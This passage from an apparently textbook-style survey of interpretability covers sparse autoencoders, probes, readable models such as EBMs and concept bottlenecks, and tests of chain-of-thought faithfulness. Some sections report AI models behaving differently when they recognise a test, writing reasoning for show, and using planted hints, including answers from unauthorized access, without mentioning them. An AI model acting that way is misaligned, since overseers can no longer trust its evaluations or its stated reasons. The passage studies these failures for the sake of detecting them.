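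The cause is the cut-off between the strongest $k$ features and the rest. Rare features often lie just above it, so a slight change in wording can move another feature ahead of them. In the group closest to the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. Some of these losses may not be errors, because a feature may respond to the wording that the paraphrase changed. But an investigator who chooses the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error may get one whose rare features are less reliable, and rare features are often what she is searching for.

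### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to reconstruct how a model gets from one active feature to another on a given prompt, which a list of features doesn't show. Researchers replace parts of the network with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. They then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones, which gives a graph from the prompt to the answer. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two findings by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). In one, a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it" and then a line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active when the second line began, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, and changing the features confirmed this. In the other, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a feature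 for sums of roughly 40 and 50 with one for a final digit of 5. Few people would have guessed either route. However, the graph describes the replacement network, so it can be wrong wherever that network differs from the original.

### Turning activations into text

Other methods do without a dictionary and describe activations in words. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about the activations of the model under study, such as what that model has inferred about the user. The natural language autoencoders of 2026 use one model to describe an activation and another to try to reconstruct it from the description. Both approaches produce readable answers immediately, but those answers still need to be checked.

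Barez and colleagues report two discouraging results from 2026. Karvonen and colleagues found that agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour in altered situations no better than agents with only the transcript. Li and colleagues showed that standard tests of these tools can be passed without the activations. A correct description may therefore come from the describing model's general knowledge. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that such a model can invent the thoughts it reports, and that nobody can trace an explanation to a particular part of the activation. A sensible control is to supply activations from an unrelated input and see whether the description changes.

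### The price of searching widely

Suppose the developer wants to know why her scorer gave safe ratings to some borrowers who later defaulted. She has a dictionary of 16,000 features and tests whether each one is more active in these borrowers' files than in others. If she counts every result with $p < 0.01$ as a hit, she should expect about 160 hits even if no feature is related to the errors.

False hits can outnumber real ones even when some features are truly related to the errors. If 40 features are related and the test detects 80% of them, she gets 32 real hits and still about 160 false ones. About five out of six hits are false, and each false hit may have a convincing name.

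A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Here, 0.05 / 16,000 is about 0.000003. With this threshold, the chance of one or more false hits is at most 5%. The stricter threshold also makes the tests less sensitive, so to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect, she would need roughly 2.6 times as many files as with a threshold of 0.01.

Splitting the data is often more practical. She can search one half with the loose threshold and retest the 192 hits on the other half. At $p < 0.01$, fewer than two false hits should survive the retest, along with about 26 of the real ones. But she must count every search she made. Searching five layers with three dictionaries each amounts to 240,000 tests, even if she reports only the best dictionary.

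Testing on fresh data removes flukes but not misleading patterns that occur in both halves. If the missed defaulters mostly came from one branch of the bank, a feature for that branch's way of filling in forms will pass the second test too. Comparisons between models can also mislead. Some SAE-based methods look for features that fine-tuning added, but Barez and colleagues warn that these methods can flag an old feature as new because its direction has rotated.

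### Comparisons with supervised probes

One might expect SAEs to produce better probes as well, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features has less opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns than a dense probe, which can use every activation. Smith and colleagues tested this by detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution ones, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). Some test examples paired a harmful text with a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capitals, so a probe could not succeed by spotting dangerous words.

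Dense linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the out-of-distribution examples. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes worked on examples like those in training but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the task needed.

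The SAE was still useful in this study because its features revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the probes. They acknowledge that this may have favoured the dense probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they tried several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on validation data, because someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test result will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. When they added SAE probes to the options, this method selected one in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result became slightly worse.

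Kantamneni and colleagues also made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, unbalanced the classes, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with altered test inputs, such as translated texts, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

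Because the features were readable, a probe could be repaired by removing irrelevant ones. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024. But simple methods without SAEs matched SAEs at finding faults in datasets, the use that had looked most promising in Google DeepMind's study.

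AxBench (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers both detecting and steering. As Peng and colleagues summarize it, the benchmark tested whether methods could detect each of 500 concepts in generated texts. Four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, did better than the SAE. In the steering test, the model had to mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while keeping its answer fluent and relevant. Prompting and fine-tuning worked better than strengthening an SAE feature.

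Peng and colleagues' explanation for the detection results is that the SAE's output is computed entirely from the original activations, so it cannot contain more information about a concept than they do, and in practice it contains less. Simplification can still help when data are scarce or misleading, but these experiments tested for that benefit and showed none.

### Known features and random baselines

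These comparisons don't show whether SAEs find the concepts a model actually uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active in each example. In the more realistic of two settings, some features were common and most were rare.

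In the realistic setting, all four types of SAE reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the known features, almost all of them common ones, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is right. In a simpler setting where all features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three found almost none. The popular summary that SAEs recover 9% of features is therefore too broad.

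For real activations, the researchers compared trained SAEs with partly random versions. One froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. A third let the directions move only within a limited angle of where they started.

| Test | Best-matching random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
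| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The detection result shows another danger of large dictionaries. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with almost any given concept by chance. Such a direction carries real information about the concept, so unlike a statistical fluke, it will pass a test on fresh data, even though the model may not use it as a unit.

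The baselines that came closest on most tests were only partly random. In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction could therefore still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its start, so these SAEs could learn a good deal. With directions completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts was 0.57–0.62, so training clearly helps. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of SAEs.

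### Searching for what nobody has named

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results for detection and steering, where the user names the concept at the start. But they argue that SAEs are much better suited to searches, where the user is trying to find the concept, because a dictionary gives the investigator a long but manageable list of candidates to sort through.

The main example is a study of news headlines by Movva and colleagues (2025). An SAE turned each headline into a set of features, a program picked the features that predicted how many readers engaged with the headline, and a language model named those features. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model, topic modelling, or using the text representations without an SAE, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. In other studies, researchers used SAE features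 to find that people rating chatbot answers often preferred toxic ones, and that a larger OLMo2 model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings.

The argument fits the probe comparisons well, since all of those tasks used concepts chosen in advance. The headline study is also a fair kind of test, because it compared SAEs with other ways of searching. But Movva helped to lead both that study and the position paper, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. The available independent evidence is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues found the dataset faults by simpler means. Barez and colleagues also describe a method by Kempf and colleagues (2026) in which a language model reads pairs of answers from two models and proposes how the models differ. Using only queries, this method matched an SAE-based method on many measures and found more abstract differences.

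Peng and colleagues also address unreliable features. Once a search suggests a concept, the investigator can label the data for that concept directly and check the connection without the SAE. If the developer's feature suggests that seasonal workers cause the scorer's errors, she can mark which borrowers were seasonal workers and count the errors. A wrongly named feature then wastes some of her time but does not lead to a false conclusion.

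This check catches false leads, but not what the search missed. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the missed features were mostly rare, and in the paraphrase test, rare features were also the least stable. An SAE is therefore a reasonable source of ideas when the developer has run out of her own, but if it finds nothing suspicious, she has learned very little about whether the scorer is sound.

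### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, then cut back. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations. The team learned more once it tried to use SAEs. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but linear probes and steering vectors worked better for detecting or changing a known concept.

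Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* develops a general approach from this experience. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The task can be about understanding a model, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, but the approach does not require a complete account of the model.

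The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognized the tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a contrasting prompt, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Google DeepMind notes that SAEs did no better than this difference vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. It also acknowledges that such results are hard to interpret, because an intervention may do more than remove the model's awareness of the test.

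*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if white-box research always has to beat black-box baselines on a measurable task, this approach will select for work that improves scores on that task rather than work that produces understanding. Google DeepMind's answer is to keep checking whether the task still tracks the goal, but this helps only if researchers can tell when it doesn't.

Leo Gao defends the older aim of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. The printed values give small and sometimes misleading clues, while a proper debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop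 working.

Gao points to measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, and that full understanding may be impossible.

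A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal makes sense. The commenter argues that a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that even one fully reliable answer about it requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the result. The commenter also asks what would still separate the ambitious programme from the pragmatic one if researchers settled for answers that are only more reliable than before. Neither side wants to abandon the other's research, and they disagree largely about where the next researcher's time would do the most good.

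The pragmatic advice is easier to follow for someone who needs to explain an existing model now. Gao's small circuits come from models his team trained from scratch with very few connections. He thinks the technique could be extended to existing models, but until then, the bank would have to replace its scorer to benefit from it.

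## Models built to explain their own predictions

The bank could replace its scoring model with one whose explanation is part of the calculation. If the bank then refuses an applicant, it can find the reason in the steps that produced her score, because the calculation is either short enough to read or uses named concepts as intermediate steps.

### Models that people can read directly

A short list of rules can be a complete model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest.

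A program called CORELS found these rules by minimizing

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically. It found the best list for this dataset in under a minute. Older decision-tree programs add one condition at a time without looking for the best overall combination. Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

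A scoring system makes a prediction by adding up points. Rudin describes one with five items, produced by a program called RiskSLIM, that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. Among the items, two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no points from the other items can therefore work out for himself that his predicted risk is 73.1%.

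An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + \dots$$

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, is a modern model of this type. An applicant can look at the income curve near her own income to see whether earning slightly more would lower her predicted risk, which she could not learn from a SHAP score. With such a model, the developer of the pneumonia model could have seen directly that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

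A purely additive model cannot represent interactions. In the earlier Shapley value example, the risk was 0.2 with neither a missed payment nor a large debt, 0.5 with only the missed payment, 0.3 with only the debt and 0.9 with both. If the four groups are equally common, the best additive model predicts 0.125, 0.575, 0.375 and 0.825, so it is off by 0.075 for each group. Adding a term for the combination of missed payment and debt removes the error. But a model with forty inputs has 780 possible pairs, too many extra terms for anyone to take in.

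Correlated inputs also make the curves harder to interpret. If the file lists both monthly and annual income, the model may divide the effect of income between two curves, and an applicant who reads only one will underestimate how much her income matters.

### Concept bottleneck models

Rules and curves need meaningful inputs, such as income and debt. They don't work for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a letter attached to a loan application. A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to turn such inputs into named concepts, then computes its output from them with a simple formula, usually a weighted sum.

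Suppose the bank's new model reads the whole application and predicts three concepts:

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable income | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Long repayment history | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| High debt | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | | | **2.3** |

If the bank refuses applications with a score above 1, it refuses this one, mainly because of "unstable income". A loan officer who sees that the irregular payments were parental leave can correct the value for "unstable income" to 0. The score then falls to 0.5 and the bank approves the loan. With an ordinary network, the officer could overrule the decision but could not correct the error that led to it.

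Training the model requires concept labels as well as final outcomes. With 100,000 past borrowers and 20 concepts, the bank would need two million concept labels. A probe for one concept needs far fewer, because the network already exists and the developer only has to label a sample.

The list of concepts may also be incomplete. Suppose having a guarantor makes repayment much more likely, but none of the concepts covers guarantors. Two applicants with the same three concept values then get the same score, even if only one has a guarantor. The bank can add a concept once it notices the problem, but it must then label the data again and retrain the model.

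If the list of concepts is incomplete, the network can also learn to encode extra information in the concept values, which researchers call leakage. For example, the network might predict 0.90 for unstable income if an applicant has a guarantor and 0.96 if she does not. Both values mean "yes", but with a weight of 2 the difference changes the score by 0.12. Training the network and the formula together encourages leakage because the extra information improves predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The model's explanation would correctly show how much "sports" contributed to an output, but the concept's name would be misleading.

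When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, they dealt with this leakage by training the two parts separately. They fitted the formula to the true concept labels, so it could not learn to use hidden differences between predicted values. However, the formula then cannot use anything outside the list of concepts, so missing concepts reduce accuracy. The developer can check for leakage by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 and measuring accuracy again. A large drop may indicate leakage, but it can also occur because rounding removes information about how uncertain the model is about a concept.

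Even without leakage, the network that predicts the concepts remains opaque. The loan officer can see that "unstable income" raised the score, but not why the network classified the applicant's income as unstable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of models designed to be interpretable, because the design often constrains only part of the model. One of its examples is attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each of its intermediate results. People often read these weights as the importance of individual words, but earlier layers may already have combined information from different words.

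Prototype networks don't need concept labels. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on. But a user sees only that two parts count as similar, and has to guess whether the network is responding to their colour, shape or texture.

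### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that organizations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A simpler imitation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched perfectly, the organization could use it and discard the original. If the imitation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, an applicant cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10%.

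An imitation can also match a model's predictions while using different information. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so race may have helped the linear model fit the scores even if COMPAS uses only age, criminal history and other facts that correlate with race.

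Complicated models also make user errors more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers, so if 1% of answers contain a typing error, about 73% of forms will have at least one. COMPAS also does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, though they would see it immediately in a model they could read.

Much greater accuracy might justify these drawbacks, but Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model. Her credit-scoring example is a 2018 competition in which FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and explain it. An additive model performed just as well and won a prize. In a project on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions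 about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin explains why this might happen in many fields using the Rashomon set, the set of all models about as accurate as the best one. Many different models often fit limited data about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. This would at least make organizations try them.

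The three-rule CORELS model matches the accuracy of COMPAS on data from one Florida county, but this is little evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is a secret, elaborate questionnaire designed by experts, not a product of machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Her observation that standard machine-learning methods also predict reoffending no better than the three rules is more relevant.

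### The critics

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) accept much of Rudin's concern but find her argument too general. They think her objection to post-hoc explanations may hold for methods that use only inputs and outputs, but not for all methods that examine a model's internals. Activation patching, for example, tests the original network rather than an imitation of it. They also cite image methods that passed a faithfulness test that others failed. This is fairly weak evidence that those methods are reliable, because passing one test rules out one kind of failure.

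An incomplete explanation can also be useful, as when LIME showed that the wolf classifier was detecting snow. This answers Rudin's objection when the goal is debugging, but an incomplete explanation does not help an applicant who wants to know every reason she was refused.

Rudin believes a readable model could often find any pattern that an opaque one uses. Crook and colleagues' strongest objection is that this is unlikely for images and language, because researchers spent decades designing features for these tasks by hand, with poor results, until deep networks learned their own. People recognize faces easily but cannot write down how they do it in terms of pixels.

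They also question the Rashomon argument, because Rudin has not shown that the Rashomon set is usually large, or that a large set will contain a simple model. A decision tree is no longer readable once it has thousands of branches. Even if a good simple model exists, finding it may take too long, since finding the best decision tree is computationally hard. Rudin says only that such models probably exist and may be hard to find.

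Crook and colleagues therefore want to compare the two approaches with equal resources. If one team spends six months refining a readable model, another should get six months to investigate an opaque one. Crook and colleagues agree with Rudin that high-stakes decisions justify this kind of effort.

### The accuracy cost on tabular data

The bank's data are tabular, with a row for each borrower and a column for each fact. Readable models have their best chance of matching the accuracy of more complex ones on this kind of data. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), citing earlier work, describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to random forests and XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees.

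*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that an additive model with smooth curves performed slightly worse than an opaque model, with an AUC of 0.900 compared with 0.917. If the bank's models differed by this much, the opaque one would correctly rank about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a reliable borrower. Over many loans this could be worth a lot of money, but better data might gain the bank just as much.

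The same study partly supports people who prefer to explain opaque models. It turned explanations into predictors and measured how much less accurate they were than the opaque model. The difference was small on its datasets, so a user could keep the more accurate model and still learn most of what an additive one would have shown. However, the result applies to the explanations taken together, not to the explanation of any one refusal.

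Some newer designs try to close the gap. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network for tabular data readable. In its developers' tests, it did better than other interpretable models on nearly all datasets. It matched XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly behind on three others. However, users have to trust the names given to the network's learned features, which they don't have to do with an income curve.

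Whether these models are less accurate than others depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but less accurate when the outcome depends on interactions between many inputs. Combinations of decision trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, so they may be a better benchmark.

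Readable models also differ in performance and training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best at predicting amounts. Properties of the dataset helped to predict how the methods ranked on that task. The ranking was harder to predict when the task was sorting cases into classes, such as default and repayment, so the bank should test several methods on its own data. Methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train.

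### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, applies a concept bottleneck to text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe how they built it, and all the results below come from the developer.

The training text was too large to label by hand, so Guide Labs first had another language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags. Programs grouped these into about 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tones such as sarcasm. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts to new passages and labelled over a trillion tokens.

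People in a pilot study rated how well different names fitted the words associated with a concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts. This shows that the names make sense, but not that the labeller applied them to the right passages. Guide Labs checked the labelling mainly by using a language model as judge, and counted a label as successful if the concept was at least minimally present.

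An ordinary language model ends its calculation with a row of activations $h$. It multiplies this row by a set of weights $W_y$ to get a score for each possible token $y$. Steerling first splits the row into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the contribution of the named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ comes from about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever these two parts leave out. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

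$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

The first two terms can be split further into the contributions of single concepts. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the total is 8. This calculation is exact, whereas SHAP usually has to estimate its scores by sampling.

The parts add up exactly because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, and they would do so even if the concepts were meaningless. The share of the score that the named concepts explain matters more. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 0.876 of the size of the contributions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. In the example above, it would be 7/8, or 0.875, although the named concepts supply only an eighth of the score. Removing the remainder would raise the figure to 1, but Guide Labs kept the remainder because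 the model performed noticeably worse without it.

Leakage is possible here too. To discourage it, Guide Labs often replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during pretraining, the main phase of training. The network that computes $h$ is still opaque, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

Steerling also offers a better baseline for integrated gradients. It was trained to fill in hidden words, so its mask token already represents missing information. A baseline of all zeros has no such meaning for most models. However, the points between the mask token and the actual word are still unlike real text.

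The concept module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling's benchmark scores are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Because those models differ from Steerling in many other ways, this comparison cannot show how much the concept module affects performance. In a better test, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module, across a thousandfold range of computation. It found that the module reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Other teams have yet to confirm whether this holds for much larger models.

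The concepts were less successful as controls. When researchers tried to steer the model after pretraining, about a third of the concepts they tested never became active at any strength they tried. Steering expressed the requested concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept expression and text quality, prompting scored 1.156 and steering 1.020. Guide Labs attributed this to the lack of steering during pretraining and added steering to a later phase. Knowing exactly how a concept contributes to a prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the concept will produce good text.

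### Weight-sparse training

Weight-sparse training forces most of a network's weights to zero, which makes the network easier to follow because each activation has only a few connections. If every activation depends on three in the previous layer, each depends on at most 81 activations four layers earlier. In an ordinary network, it could depend on all of them. RiskSLIM also keeps the number of non-zero weights small, but its scoring systems have only a handful, while even a sparse language model may have millions.

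The method needs no concept labels, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts matter. Barez and colleagues list it with other ways of building interpretability into a network, such as training for sparse features or sparse attention. Leo Gao cites small circuits from models of this type as evidence of progress.

A researcher who traces a path through such a network follows the model's own connections, whereas circuit tracing usually works on a replacement network. But the activations come without names, so she has to interpret them like the features of a sparse autoencoder, with the same risk of mistakes. In Steerling, by contrast, many concepts have names from the start, but the network that activates them is as densely connected as any other.

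A network with few connections may also need to be larger to reach the same accuracy. Its table of connection weights is mostly zeros, but this does not necessarily save time, because ordinary processors multiply full tables efficiently.

### Choosing before training

The bank could add a concept layer to its current scorer and continue training, but this would produce a new model that might make different decisions and would need new tests. Madsen and colleagues also expect this approach to give weaker guarantees than including concepts from the start.

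Replacing a tabular scorer is still fairly easy. The bank already has the records, so a developer can train an EBM and a few other readable models and compare them with the scorer on recent loans. If the difference in performance is negligible, the bank has little reason to keep an opaque model that needs separate methods to explain it.

Building a language model this way takes much more computing. Steerling's pretraining alone took 320 processors about 21 days. During that time, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The team traced the drop to hiding too many words during training, but only after the run had finished. It then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens to correct this and other problems.

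Few banks could afford this, and Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues observed in 2024 that many firms lack the expertise to build interpretable models. These firms start with a model someone else trained and think about explanations later, when only post-hoc methods are left. A bank that trains its own loan-scoring model can reconsider whether to make it interpretable each time it retrains.

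## Explanations that a language model writes about its answers

A bank that cannot afford to train its own interpretable language model can still ask an ordinary one to explain its answers in words. Suppose the bank uses a commercial model to read the letters attached to loan applications and recommend approval or refusal. The model can write its reasons before the recommendation, together with it, or later when a loan officer asks for them.

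### Reasons with, before and after the answer

A developer can train a model to give a short reason, or rationale, with each answer. This requires examples in which people have explained why an answer is right. The e-SNLI dataset, which Camburu and colleagues published in 2018, contains such reasons for more than half a million pairs of sentences. Google trained its 2020 model WT5 on datasets of this kind to write a label followed by an explanation.

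The training examples contain people's reasons for the correct answer, so training rewards the model for sounding like those people. Its explanations can therefore be plausible without being faithful. WT5 also writes the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the label.

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers, so nobody has to write the reasons by hand.

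A language model needs no special training to explain an answer after giving it. If a loan officer asks "Why did you recommend refusal?", the model writes a reply that fits the conversation so far, including its own recommendation.

### Joint or post-hoc

Researchers disagree on how to classify a chain of thought. It seems to count as self-explaining under the definition by Danilevsky and colleagues, which predates the technique, because the model writes it in the same run as the answer. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, list it with post-hoc methods such as probes and SHAP. They argue that ordinary training does not tie the text to the computation behind the answer, so a model can write an argument that sounds correct but reach the answer in another way. They have an interest in this classification because they offer the alternative, but their point about training is sound.

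One definition depends on when the explanation appears, and the other on whether training guarantees a link to the answer. By the definition given earlier, a chain of thought is joint and a reply to a follow-up question is post-hoc, but neither label settles whether the explanation is faithful. For a prompt $x$, a model produces the reasoning $c$ and the answer $y$ with probability

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c).$$

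The last factor contains both $x$ and $c$, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but the model can also get the answer directly from the prompt and write reasoning that leads up to it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that used probes to show that models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning for show. An explanation given in reply to a follow-up question may still happen to be accurate.

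### The hint test

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C. Then they ask it again with an added sentence, for example that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The test needs no access to the model's weights, because the researchers planted the cause and so already know it.

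*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the early work on these explanations. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on this reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

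Anthropic's 2025 study applied the hint test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It used questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as an expert's opinion, while others involved cheating, such as an answer obtained through unauthorized access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

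Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and five kinds of hint changed the answer in a total of 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained almost none of this variation.

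The results depend heavily on the hint and the judge. Young used a second procedure, which accepted any chain containing certain keywords and passed the rest to three other language models.

| What the hint offered | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
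| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword check would pass a chain that mentions the professor and then presents the answer as worked out independently. Claude Sonnet 4 classified chains by whether the reasoning relied on the hint, which probably explains much of the difference for professors' opinions.

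DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave with other prompts.

Some answers may change for reasons unrelated to the hint. If any small change to the prompt moves 3% of answers to the hinted option, and the hint moves 30%, then a tenth of the changed answers were not influenced by the hint, and their explanations have no reason to mention it. Researchers can estimate this share by asking the question again with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint.

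### Cues from emails, files and browsing history

The bank's model might also look up an applicant's emails or earlier files, where it could pick up cues that are not in the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on scenarios such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received information about the user's preferences, for example that the user was conservative. This information was either a plain summary or raw material such as browsing history, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

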